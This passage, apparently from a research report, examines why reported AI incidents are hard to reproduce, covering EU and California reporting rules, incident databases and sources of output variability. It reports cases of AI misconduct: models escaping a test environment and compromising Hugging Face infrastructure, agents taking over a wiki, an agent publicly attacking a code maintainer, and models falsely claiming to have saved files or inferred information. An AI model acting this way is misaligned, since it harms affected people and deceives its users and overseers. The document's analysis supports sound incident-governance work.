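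The list's nine items come much closer to what a replication needs. They include the chain of events, the model involved, evidence of the model's involvement, and a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used". Of the three sets of rules, only this one mentions inputs. However, the glossary's definition of a version covers differences in fine-tuning, tools and safety measures, which is not quite the same as a dated snapshot, and "inputs" could mean anything from a one-line summary to a complete log.

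The inputs may also arrive late. A company has between 2 and 15 days to submit its initial report, depending on the kind of harm, and that report only has to contain the first seven items. The root cause analysis, with the inputs, is due in the final report, up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Until then, the company submits a progress report every four weeks with whatever has become available. Because developers keep logs for a limited time, a company that learns of an incident late may no longer have any logs to attach.

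One of the code's recitals addresses this problem, stating that the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company hears of an incident, which justifies keeping track of it beforehand. Signatories also agree to keep what they gather for at least five years. But they have to supply the nine items only to the best of their knowledge, and if something is missing, they can just record that in the report.

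The same document sets a reproducibility standard for tests that companies run on their own models, but not for incident reports. It defines a reproducible evaluation as one that gives consistent results with the same input data, code and conditions, and lists giving the data and code to the AI Office as one way to demonstrate reproducibility.

The Commission has also published a template for these reports, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates to 4 November 2025. The nine items in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* match those in the code. The law firm says one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official reading a report with no inputs could not easily tell whether the inputs were still to come.

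Companies have begun to file reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and to the AI Office. OpenAI also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the Commission confirmed in September that it had received this report, but did not say when it arrived or which provision it came under.

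The code places such filings under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act, so their contents stay with the authorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a news report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details in November, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. If the Commission still needed to ask for the number of incidents, the reports it already held probably fell far short of what anyone would need to reproduce those incidents.

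### California

SB 53 requires much less. A report of a "critical safety incident" has to give the date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could meet all four requirements without naming the model. The statute sets a minimum, so the state could request more. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend the report but does not have to.

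The rules seem designed mainly for speed. Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A short statement is enough for officials responding to an emergency, but it would give an engineer very little information.

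Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The law exempts developers' reports from public records requests, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and aggregated, without anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Readers could use this account to see how often incidents happen, but not to replicate any of them.

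The law also covers few events. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists deaths or injuries that result from tampering with or stealing a model's weights or from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

The shop's coffee-machine advice would not qualify under that list, and a retailer's support assistant is not normally a high-risk system in the EU. The code of practice might apply if the customer's injuries were serious and the model's developer found out about them. Signatories agree to check social media, press reports and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, so the developer could in principle find the customer's post. But the post did not say which model the shop was using, and the customer had no way of knowing.

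## What published AI incident records and case reports contain

Reports filed under these laws stay with the authorities, so most people who want to reproduce an AI failure have to use public sources: incident databases, news stories, social media posts and whatever the developer discloses. No published study appears to have counted how often these sources give the model version, system prompt, sampling settings or exact inputs. But several studies that examined the same sources for other reasons give a good idea of which details are usually missing and why.

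### The AI Incident Database

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience of running the database to review it when it held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 third-party reports about them. Editors often lack facts such as the exact model weights or the configuration of the system around the model. Sometimes a company has the information but the editors cannot get it. In other cases nobody can recover it, because the logs never captured the relevant input or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

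This account comes from experienced editors, who did not count how many of the 750 incidents lacked a model version or any other item. The structure of the records supports their account, however. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists seven data fields for an incident in the database: an ID number, a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The system's name has no field. The AIAAIC Repository has fields for the system's name and technology, but none for its version, system prompt, sampling settings or inputs. An editor could put these details in the description, but the AI Incident Database keeps its summaries short.

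The lack of technical detail can make it hard to tell one failure from another. Paeth and colleagues found that if one car brakes unexpectedly on a highway and another of the same model misreads a stop sign, the reports often contain no technical information that would distinguish the two accidents. Causes are also hard to identify. Ezell and colleagues cite a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database's classification of technical causes lists the cause as "distributional bias", but with more information, an investigator might have traced the remarks to something specific, such as the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers during training. The classification does mark each cause as known or merely potential, but annotators had applied it to only 188 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote.

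Developers and deployers could fill many of these gaps. Since 2023 the editors have tagged official responses from the companies involved, hoping they would explain what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found tagged responses for 48 of the 962 incidents (5.0%) in a copy of the database downloaded on 10 March 2025, and for 5.8% of incidents added since the tagging began. Companies may have made other statements that nobody submitted or tagged, so these percentages probably understate how often they respond. But a response only has to acknowledge the incident, so fewer than 48 may include technical details.

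Incidents that official bodies investigate are the main exception. Richards and colleagues describe a study whose author identified 24 sources of risk from public documents about a fatal crash involving an autonomous vehicle. He could do this because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database had no such investigation.

### A registry that records what is unknown

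*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents. When a source does not establish a detail, the registry marks the field as unknown instead of leaving it out, so readers can tell that someone looked for it. The researchers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a source that the researchers could open and a quotation from it that established the event. They kept another 52 leads separate because they could not find a source that met this standard.

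For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources did not establish what had happened to the safeguards around the agent, such as whether the agent had bypassed them, so Kumar and colleagues left this field out of their quantitative analysis. They also excluded the agent's privileges over its tools and the size of any financial loss, because too few sources covered them. Too few sources also covered the agent's authority and whether its actions could be reversed.

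Tool access was listed as unknown in all 487 records. The field presumably covers something more exact than whether an agent had tools, such as which permissions the operator had granted, because the coding agent that deleted a production database at Replit must have had some way to reach it. Someone reproducing the incident would need to know those permissions, since an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it.

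The gaps are more striking because many of these reports came from specialists. Security researchers or vendors disclosed 199 of the events as vulnerabilities, and another 86 were research demonstrations. People who write such reports have usually studied the system closely, so they can be expected to include more technical detail than a journalist or an ordinary user. However, one curator assigned or settled all the labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so the study could not measure how often two people would independently agree that a detail was missing.

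The registry cannot supply the missing count either. Kumar and colleagues describe fields for the route of an attack, the agent's autonomy and the harm done, among others, but none for the model version, system prompt, sampling settings or exact inputs. An "unknown" in the registry therefore never refers to one of these four items.

### Failures published with the conversation

For chatbots, the most useful evidence is often the conversation itself. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, looking for conversations that had caused or could cause trouble for the company running the chatbot. It accepted a case only if the exact conversation, or significant portions of it, was public, and ended up with 68. The dataset contains 136 examples because it also includes a copy of each conversation with the chatbot's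 replies rewritten to remove the fault.

The count of 68 shows only that researchers can find some usable conversations if they search by hand. It does not mean that about one in ten AI failures comes with a transcript, because Le Jeune and colleagues also excluded systems that work with images or sound, chatbots with a human behind them, and cases without credible evidence. The AI Incident Database also includes many events, such as car crashes, that have no conversation to publish.

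Each example has six fields: a short description of the chatbot, a link to the source, the language, the type of hazard, a label for whether the conversation is safe, and the conversation itself. The description is rarely specific. For example, the entry for a 2016 exchange in which Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust describes Tay as "a helpful assistant" designed for "generic queries". The format has no field for a model version, system prompt or sampling settings.

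The text of a conversation is enough to test a content filter, but not to test whether the chatbot would fail again. Le Jeune and colleagues ran the conversations through ten moderation systems, which look for harmful content, to see which ones would have caught the problem. Retesting the chatbots would have required the original systems, many of which had changed. In response to the incidents the researchers reviewed, companies patched the system in 19% of cases and shut it down in 12%, so anyone replaying one of those conversations today would reach a different system or none at all.

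Social media offers far more transcripts. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for posts in which an AI system appeared to deceive its user or act against instructions. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts. A language model reduced these to 183,420 that might describe such behaviour, and a stronger model found credible evidence of it in 895. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

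This study can't show what share of complaints come with a transcript, because the search collected only posts with an image or a link to a shared conversation. A shared link usually covers much more of the conversation than a screenshot and, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, nobody can doctor it. Screenshots can be faked, but they can also show agents working outside a chat window, and people often post them with an explanation of what went wrong.

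Even a complete and genuine transcript may not contain everything the model received. In one of the 698 incidents, Google's Gemini told a user "Since you've worked with Alembic", a software tool. This information came from stored personal context, but when the user asked about it, Gemini falsely claimed to have inferred it. Another person could copy every visible message into a new chat and never get that reply, because their account would lack the stored information.

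Publicly reported incidents are not a fair sample of all AI failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record, and report it somewhere that a database will pick it up. Shocking chatbot replies that spread on social media are more likely to get through all of these steps than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes. Because such replies are also easy to screenshot, public records may make AI failures in general look better documented than they are.

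### The nearest available counts

Thirty percent of the Android reports had no information about the environment, but there is no comparable figure for AI reports. The closest counts are of research papers about language models, and researchers have much more reason than the public to record what they used.

In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) examined 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences, all published from 2022 onwards and all using language models to automate programming work.

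| Information | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92.3% |
| Exact version, such as a dated snapshot | 16.4% |
| At least one configuration parameter | 69.9% |
| Prompts word for word | 69.6% |

A name such as "gpt-3.5" did not count as an exact version. Researchers were about four times as likely to print their prompts in full as to identify the exact version of the model that received them. They wrote the prompts themselves and had them to hand, but the exact version is easy to overlook when a program calls a model by a short name. Temperature was the parameter mentioned most often, 131 times.

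Medical researchers reported even less. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbots giving health advice and found only one that fully described the model version. Thirty-six studies (26%) did not describe the model's characteristics at all. "Fully described" may be a stricter test than the one Korn and colleagues used, and the medical papers are older, since Huo and colleagues searched for them in October 2023. How researchers accessed the models may also explain part of the difference. A programmer who calls a model through an API chooses a version and can set the temperature, while someone who types questions into ChatGPT's website generally does neither.

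*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability of German Online Medical Texts* aimed to reproduce the experience of ordinary people looking for health information. It notes that chat interfaces do not always let users change settings such as temperature, and that the exact model versions used in the study are no longer publicly available.

People who post about an AI failure resemble those ordinary users more than software engineers. They have no reviewers to satisfy and often can't see the version, so their reports probably identify the exact version less often than software engineering papers, 16.4% of which did. This is an inference from a different kind of document, and it does not extend to every item. A user who shares a link to a conversation gives their own messages word for word, while 30% of the software engineering papers did not give their prompts that way.

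### Five documented cases

Individual cases show more clearly who had the missing information. The five below are unusually well documented, and for three of them a company or owner later disclosed something the first reporters could not have known. Because they were chosen for that reason, they can't show how often any item is missing. The ratings apply to each failure as the named researchers describe it, and other documents may contain more. "Partly stated" means the account includes something useful for replication but not the complete item.

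| Failure and account | Model version | System prompt | Sampling settings | Exact inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's BlenderBot calls a Dutch politician a terrorist, 2022 (Le Jeune and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated: the messages, but no search results |
| A ChatGPT update makes GPT-4o overly flattering, April 2025 (Ezell and colleagues) | Partly stated: model name and date of the update | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
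| xAI's Grok brings up South Africa in unrelated conversations, May 2025 (Ezell and colleagues) | Not stated | Partly stated: the purpose of a changed instruction | Not stated | Not stated |
| An agent publicly attacks a software maintainer, 2026 (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | Not stated | Stated: the owner released it later | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 falsely claims to have saved files, 2026 (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | Partly stated: release number | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated: a paraphrase and a link to the original post |

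In the BlenderBot record, a user asked "Who is a terrorist?", and the chatbot named Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The record includes the messages on both sides but no search results. BlenderBot could search the internet, and any text it found before answering would have been part of its input. Without that text, nobody can tell whether the model invented the accusation or took it from a web page.

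In the ChatGPT case, users could see that the replies had become flattering, but the cause lay in how OpenAI had trained the model. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI said only that together they "may have played a part". Even a user who had saved every message and setting would have needed the updated model to reproduce the behaviour, and that model was no longer available in ChatGPT after OpenAI withdrew the update.

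xAI blamed Grok's behavior on a modified system prompt that directed the chatbot "to provide a specific response on a political topic". This cause is plausible, but a tester would need the instruction's wording to check it. Outsiders had more information about the "Ask Grok" changes of July 2025 because Neumann, Pi and Singh recorded the lines involved. A report from that week would still need a date, and preferably a time, to identify the right text.

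An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and Shambaugh wrote his own account. He was not the agent's user, so he had no access to its instructions. The agent's owner later released the system prompt, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that it was not explicitly designed to cause this behaviour. If the owner released the full prompt and gave the agent no other instructions, it is less likely that the agent was deliberately told to act this way.

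The user of Claude Opus 4.6 knew more than the other reporters, including the model's name, and had twice asked the model to check that it had saved the files. The model said it had, but the material existed only in its context window, the text it could currently draw on, and disappeared when the coding software condensed that text to make room. Reproducing the false claim would require the contents of the context window just before the model made it. Testing the data loss would also require knowing when and how the software condensed the text.

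### What the reporters could have known

App users can usually look up the environment details missing from their reports, and the reporters Bettenburg and colleagues surveyed rarely found the software version hard to provide. In the five AI cases, much of the missing information was not visible to the people who reported the failures.

Asking reporters to be more careful would therefore help mainly with dates and earlier turns of the same conversation. That would still be worthwhile, because a screenshot of the last reply often leaves out earlier messages that the user could easily have included. But however careful they were, Shambaugh could not have included the agent's system prompt, and ChatGPT users could not have explained how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o.

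The companies behind ChatGPT and Grok explained what caused their failures but did not release the materials needed to test those explanations. Such explanations can help other developers avoid the same mistake, but outsiders cannot check them without running the failing version with and without the blamed change. Among the five cases, only the owner of the matplotlib agent released one of the four items in full.

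Sometimes the company does not have the information either. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that deployers may be unable to monitor everything users put into a model's context. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. By the time a person reports an incident, the company may have deleted the logs.

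Failures that develop over long conversations are even harder to reproduce. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a lawsuit alleging that an OpenAI chatbot reinforced a user's paranoid beliefs over a sustained period before a murder-suicide. If the allegation is right, the harm built up over many exchanges, and a few quoted replies would not be enough to reproduce the chatbot's behavior. A tester would need the whole conversation history in order, anything the chatbot had stored between sessions, and the model version behind each reply, since OpenAI may have updated the model during that period.

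## Experiments on why the same AI input gives different results

Even if an incident report included the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and exact inputs, a tester who ran them again could get a different answer. A model's output is partly random, the computers that run it add small errors, and companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Researchers have measured most of these effects separately, so one can estimate how much a complete report would help.

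### Random sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token it could write next a score, called a logit. Temperature controls how the scores turn into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

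Suppose a support assistant is choosing the first word of its advice on descaling a coffee machine from three options: "rinse" with a score of 2, "check" with 1 and "add" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probability of "rinse" is therefore 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 66.5%.

| Temperature | "rinse" | "check" | "add" |
|---|---|---|---|
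| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

If only the replies that start with "add" are dangerous, dangerous replies are almost six times as common at a temperature of 1 as at 0.5. The formula is undefined at zero, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token. The assistant would then always start with "rinse", and a tester who chose zero to get stable results would never see this failure.

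Temperature also affects how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of zero, the label changed between runs for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. Some of these changes were errors by the labelling model, including at least 9 of the 81 changes found for one model at a temperature of zero.

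One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers across the 20 runs, so someone who tried it once could have reported any of these outcomes. Most requests gave much more consistent results. These rates may not apply to commercial assistants, which are far larger than the models Larsen tested.

Recording the temperature may not be enough either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that a Gemini 3 Pro agent set to a temperature of 0.7 took identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The agent's actions varied as expected only after the researchers also set top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens, to 0.95. A report that gave the temperature but not top_p could describe either behaviour.

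Some models do not let users change the temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 accept only their default temperature of 1.0, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) says that users cannot set temperature or top_p on GPT-5-series reasoning models. A report on one of these models can omit the temperature without losing information, but a tester cannot lower it to reduce randomness.

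### Different answers at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a real server can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token and should give the same answer every time. The company's researchers gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

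The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the differences grew as the texts continued.

The results differ because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds. The scores for one person's request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

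These differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. For sampling at temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical noise was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

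A single changed word in a model's output can alter its final answer, especially if the model reasons at length before replying. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with less than 2 points for the two models that did not reason at length. When they used a number format with more digits, the variation on that test almost disappeared.

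Thinking Machines Lab removed it another way, by rewriting the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Users cannot make this change on somebody else's server. They can sometimes fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling and does not remove the batching effects.

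Models that run on the tester's own computer vary much less than models reached through an API. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues asked models to extract facts from scientific abstracts at a temperature of zero. Their score reaches 100% only when every repeat is identical word for word, so even a harmless one-word difference lowers it. Llama 3 8B scored 100% on a local machine in one of their tests, while GPT-4 scored 44.3% through OpenAI's API. Perplexity Sonar, which searches the web before answering, scored between 1% and 10% across their tasks. Its search results may have changed between requests, which would mean the model received different input each time.

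Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because each action affects what they see next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that results varied across ten runs of each of six agent set-ups on software repair tasks, even at a temperature of zero. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates that about 54% of the variation in its agents' scores, even among genuine attempts, was noise between runs, which a perfect description of the configuration would not have explained.

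### Why one failed attempt proves little

If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs, a single run avoids it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a tester has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once in 50 runs and needs 149 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

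| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1 run | In 15 runs | In 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 96% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 54% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 2% | 26% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 2,995 |

The last row matters for popular products. A failure in one conversation out of 1,000 would affect about 1,000 of every million users, but a tester who ran the conversation 50 times would probably not see it.

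A tester with no failures can also work backwards to the highest failure rate that is still plausible. One standard method, the Wilson interval, looks for the rate at which a result of zero would fall 1.96 standard errors below the expected result. The standard error of a measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the limit satisfies:

$$p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

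With 15 clean runs, the limit is 3.84 divided by 18.84, or about 20%, and with 30 it is about 11%. Wang and colleagues give both figures for replications of agent incidents. Getting the limit below 2% takes 189 clean runs.

The tianpan.co blog post *From a Bug to a Behavior Rate* gives an illustrative case in which a support agent tells a customer that a refund will take seven hours, when the company's policy is seven days. The company replays the full log 100 times, but the agent never says seven hours again. By the formula above, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The post concludes that the company has correctly measured a rare output.

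That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that the replays match the original conditions. If the provider changed the model after the incident, the failure could have been common that day and impossible a week later. The company cannot tell these explanations apart by running more replays; it would need to know whether the model had changed.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

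Developers let customers request a dated snapshot of a model so that its behaviour stays stable. This is called version pinning, and Anthropic's fixed model IDs are one example. Outsiders have tried to check how stable such services are.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT. This early study is sometimes cited in discussions of silent updates, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the versions were explicitly different. The study therefore shows that behaviour can change between versions, but not that a pinned version changes. A report that gives only a product name would not reveal a change between versions.

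Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked directly for unannounced changes. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint is one company's service for one model. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which fluctuate around a stable average unless the endpoint has changed. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

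Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, although companies that host such models also supplied most of the endpoints. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. This suggests that version pinning can work, at least judging by the first token.

No company confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also picks up changes in hardware and software, and it cannot show whether users would notice any difference. Infrastructure bugs can matter to users, though, as they did in 2025 when they degraded Claude's answers.

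Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used a method that also works when a company does not reveal token probabilities. They searched for inputs that made a model alternate between two or more first tokens at a temperature of zero. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie between those tokens. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. That would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but the period was short, and the endpoints and detection method differed from the earlier study's.

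A public changelog explained one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A user who reported a failure the next day could have named the wrong model even if they copied the name correctly from their own code.

### System prompts, earlier turns and memory

Changing the system prompt can have a large effect or almost none. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested whether models refuse prompts about biological research under several system prompt framings. Refusal rates moved by 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. The paper describes Anthropic's refusal rates as a ceiling, which may explain why they moved so little.

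*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed published studies. The model's conclusions matched the originals in 80% of studies with a neutral system prompt, 82% with an added instruction to expect the claim to hold, and 77% with an added instruction to act as a sceptical reviewer. The paper found no clear evidence that the added instructions made a difference.

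These experiments show why an investigator needs the text of the prompt. Without it, nobody can tell whether a failed replication involved a model whose behaviour depends heavily on the missing instructions. The experiments changed the model's instructions on purpose, so they do not show what a one-word edit would do.

Small changes in wording can also alter replies. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated everyday requests to GPT-4o mini at a temperature of zero. When the wording of a request stayed the same, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs. When she substituted synonyms or rephrased the request, it was 57%. The study is small, has one author, and counts any difference in an answer's wording as a new answer, so it is weak evidence of how often a paraphrase would make a failure disappear. It is still a reason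 to quote the original messages instead of summarising them.

Nicholson also fed each answer back into the next request, and the share of distinct answers was 20%, close to the original 24%. That test covers only one simple kind of earlier context and does not measure what happens when a tester leaves out a previous message or a stored memory. Researchers seem to have studied the effect of such omissions much less than temperature or batching. A stored memory can decide the outcome, as with Gemini's remark about Alembic.

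### What an investigator can recover

Missing information does the most harm when nobody can recover it. If a bug report omits the app's version, an investigator can often work it out from the report's date and reinstall that version, as Wendland and colleagues did. With a hosted model, outsiders may be unable to run the version involved even if the report identifies it correctly.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would return errors after that date. OpenAI also publishes removal dates for its models. Companies that host models can have their own schedules. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives 14 days' notice before a model is retired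 and requests to it start returning an error.

Some AI models are kept after they are retired. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its staff could in principle run a retired model again for an investigation, but an outside researcher would need their help.

Hosting companies can withdraw open-weight models within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through one hosting company between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August the company had withdrawn four of them, so nobody could repeat the study as designed. Sarkar could still check much of the analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs.

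Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model's weights and enough hardware can run the model again, but may not be able to reproduce the host's software, number format or default settings. Sarkar points out that a user of a hosted service cannot even verify which weights produced an answer. An investigator who downloads the same model is therefore testing a system similar to the one that failed, and may need to try several configurations.

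| Missing item | How an investigator might recover it | When it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| App version | From the report's date and the release history | If nobody has kept that release |
| Version of a hosted model | From the deployer's logs or code | The name may survive, but outsiders cannot run the model after retirement |
| Version of an open-weight model | From the host's records, then by downloading the weights | If the host kept no record of what it ran |
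| System prompt | From the deployer's or developer's saved copies | If someone overwrote the only copy |
| Sampling settings | From the deployer's code or the API's defaults on that date | If the settings changed and nobody recorded the old ones |
| Exact inputs | From the user's transcript and the company's logs | When the company deletes the logs, except for what the user saved |
| Search results and other tool outputs | From the agent framework's logs | If nobody saved them and the sources have changed |
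| Other requests in the same batch | Probably only from the server's operator | Probably within moments, unless the operator records them |

Some of these details are easy to save when the failure happens. Rover and colleagues asked OpenAI's API for "gpt-4", and the response listed the version as gpt-4-0613. A deployer that stores the whole response, not only the text it shows to the user, keeps that information with almost no extra effort. The batch is the only detail that a deployer generally cannot record, but an investigator can do without it because repeated runs will include many different batches and still give a failure rate.

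### App failures can be intermittent too

App failures do not always recur either, so this comparison may seem unfair to AI. Some apps crash only when two operations finish in an unusual order or a network connection drops at the wrong moment. Joorabchi and colleagues classed 17% of their reports as non-reproducible, and Wendland and colleagues followed the steps in 76 reports without seeing the failure.

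Neither figure shows how many of those failures were intermittent, because missing details and differences between devices can also prevent reproduction. The 180 Android reports that Johnson and colleagues studied are even less informative about this, because reproducing each user report more than once would tend to exclude intermittent failures.

The formula for repeated runs applies to both kinds of software, so an app crash that occurs 2% of the time also takes 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. But the tester's control over conditions between attempts varies. With an app that runs entirely on the phone, the tester can keep the same release, restore the same data and repeat the steps for as long as they like. An open-weight model on a local machine offers nearly the same control. With a hosted model, the batch changes from one request to the next, and the provider may change the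 service or withdraw the model before the tester has finished.

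## Attempts to replicate reported AI agent incidents

Wang and colleagues list three earlier attempts to reproduce reported agent incidents. Squidbrake reran the reported commands from 12 incidents, Chronicle reran parts of six recorded failures with simulated model outputs, and Gensee reproduced part of one incident with a live agent. Only Gensee let a model make the harmful decision again, and none of the three used a matched control. Wang and colleagues' own project, ROGUE-AI, let a model make the decision again and used matched controls for 96 incidents. Its failed attempts are the best evidence so far of how missing information hinders replication.

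### From 253 reports to 108 replications

ROGUE-AI is a chain of AI agents, each with one job, plus ordinary programs that check their work. Its search agents found 253 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Checking these against more detailed sources led to 76 corrections. Two reports were dropped because their own sources contradicted them, and seven because they remained unconfirmed, which left 244. Of these, 199 qualified for replication because an action the agent chose had caused the harm and reproducing it would not require training a model.

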